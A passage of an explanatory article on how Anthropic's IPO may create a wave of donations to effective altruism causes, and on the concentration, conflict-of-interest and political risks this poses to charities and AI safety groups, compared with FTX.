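Much of this money will probably go to causes outside effective altruism. Anthropic's early commitments include $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs and $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco, with a food bank and a winter shelter among the first recipients. At least one founder plans to donate to a savings programme for American children that bears Trump's name. Anthropic has not decided what most of the Public Benefit Fund will support.

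But even a small share could transform the movement. If a tenth of the employees' gifts and the company's match went to effective altruism's causes over ten years, those causes would receive about $760 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving granted in 2025.

Charities are already preparing, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment in a supply of mobile phones so that it can reach more people. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and that he expected medium-sized donors to play a large part.

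Having many donors helps if they decide independently, because one person's change of mind can't close a charity. But about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, and their wealth depends on the same share price. Suppose a malaria charity, an animal welfare group and an AI safety group each receive half their income from these employees. If the share price halves and the employees give in proportion to their wealth, each group loses a quarter of its income in the same year.

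Coefficient Giving may not be a fully independent alternative, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes one conflict of interest, but if the non-profit still holds the shares and supports the same causes, its grants will also depend on Anthropic's value.

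### How this differs from FTX

FTX's donations depended on a fraud, and its bankruptcy estate could demand the money back. Anthropic's donors own shares in a listed company that must publish audited accounts. If the share price falls, charities will receive less than they hoped, but that alone would not give anyone the right to reclaim money the charities have already spent.

Employees who donate can also reduce this risk, as FTX's founders did not, by selling their shares once the restrictions end or giving them to a charity that sells them. After the sale, the money no longer depends on Anthropic. A charity can protect itself by treating a pledge as only a possibility until the cash arrives, which some Effective Ventures projects failed to do in 2022.

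The new dependence is worse in one respect, because AI safety organisations are supposed to judge companies like Anthropic, whereas few of the people FTX funded had any reason to study or regulate a cryptocurrency exchange. A research group may have to decide whether Anthropic's latest model is too dangerous to release when the wealth of the group's main donors depends on that release. This can affect the group's judgement even if the donors apply no pressure, and outsiders may distrust its conclusions even if the money has no effect.

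The timing of a loss could be particularly bad for AI safety. A serious accident with one of Anthropic's models might cut the share price sharply, just when the public most needed independent researchers to investigate it. (FTX had itself owned part of Anthropic, but its collapse told nobody anything about the safety of AI.)

Groups in other causes also face a political risk. A malaria charity that needs American officials' cooperation could find that its largest donors work for a company the White House regards as an enemy. Critics used foreign aid to discredit AI safety in September, and they could do the reverse if Anthropic's employees become major donors to global health.
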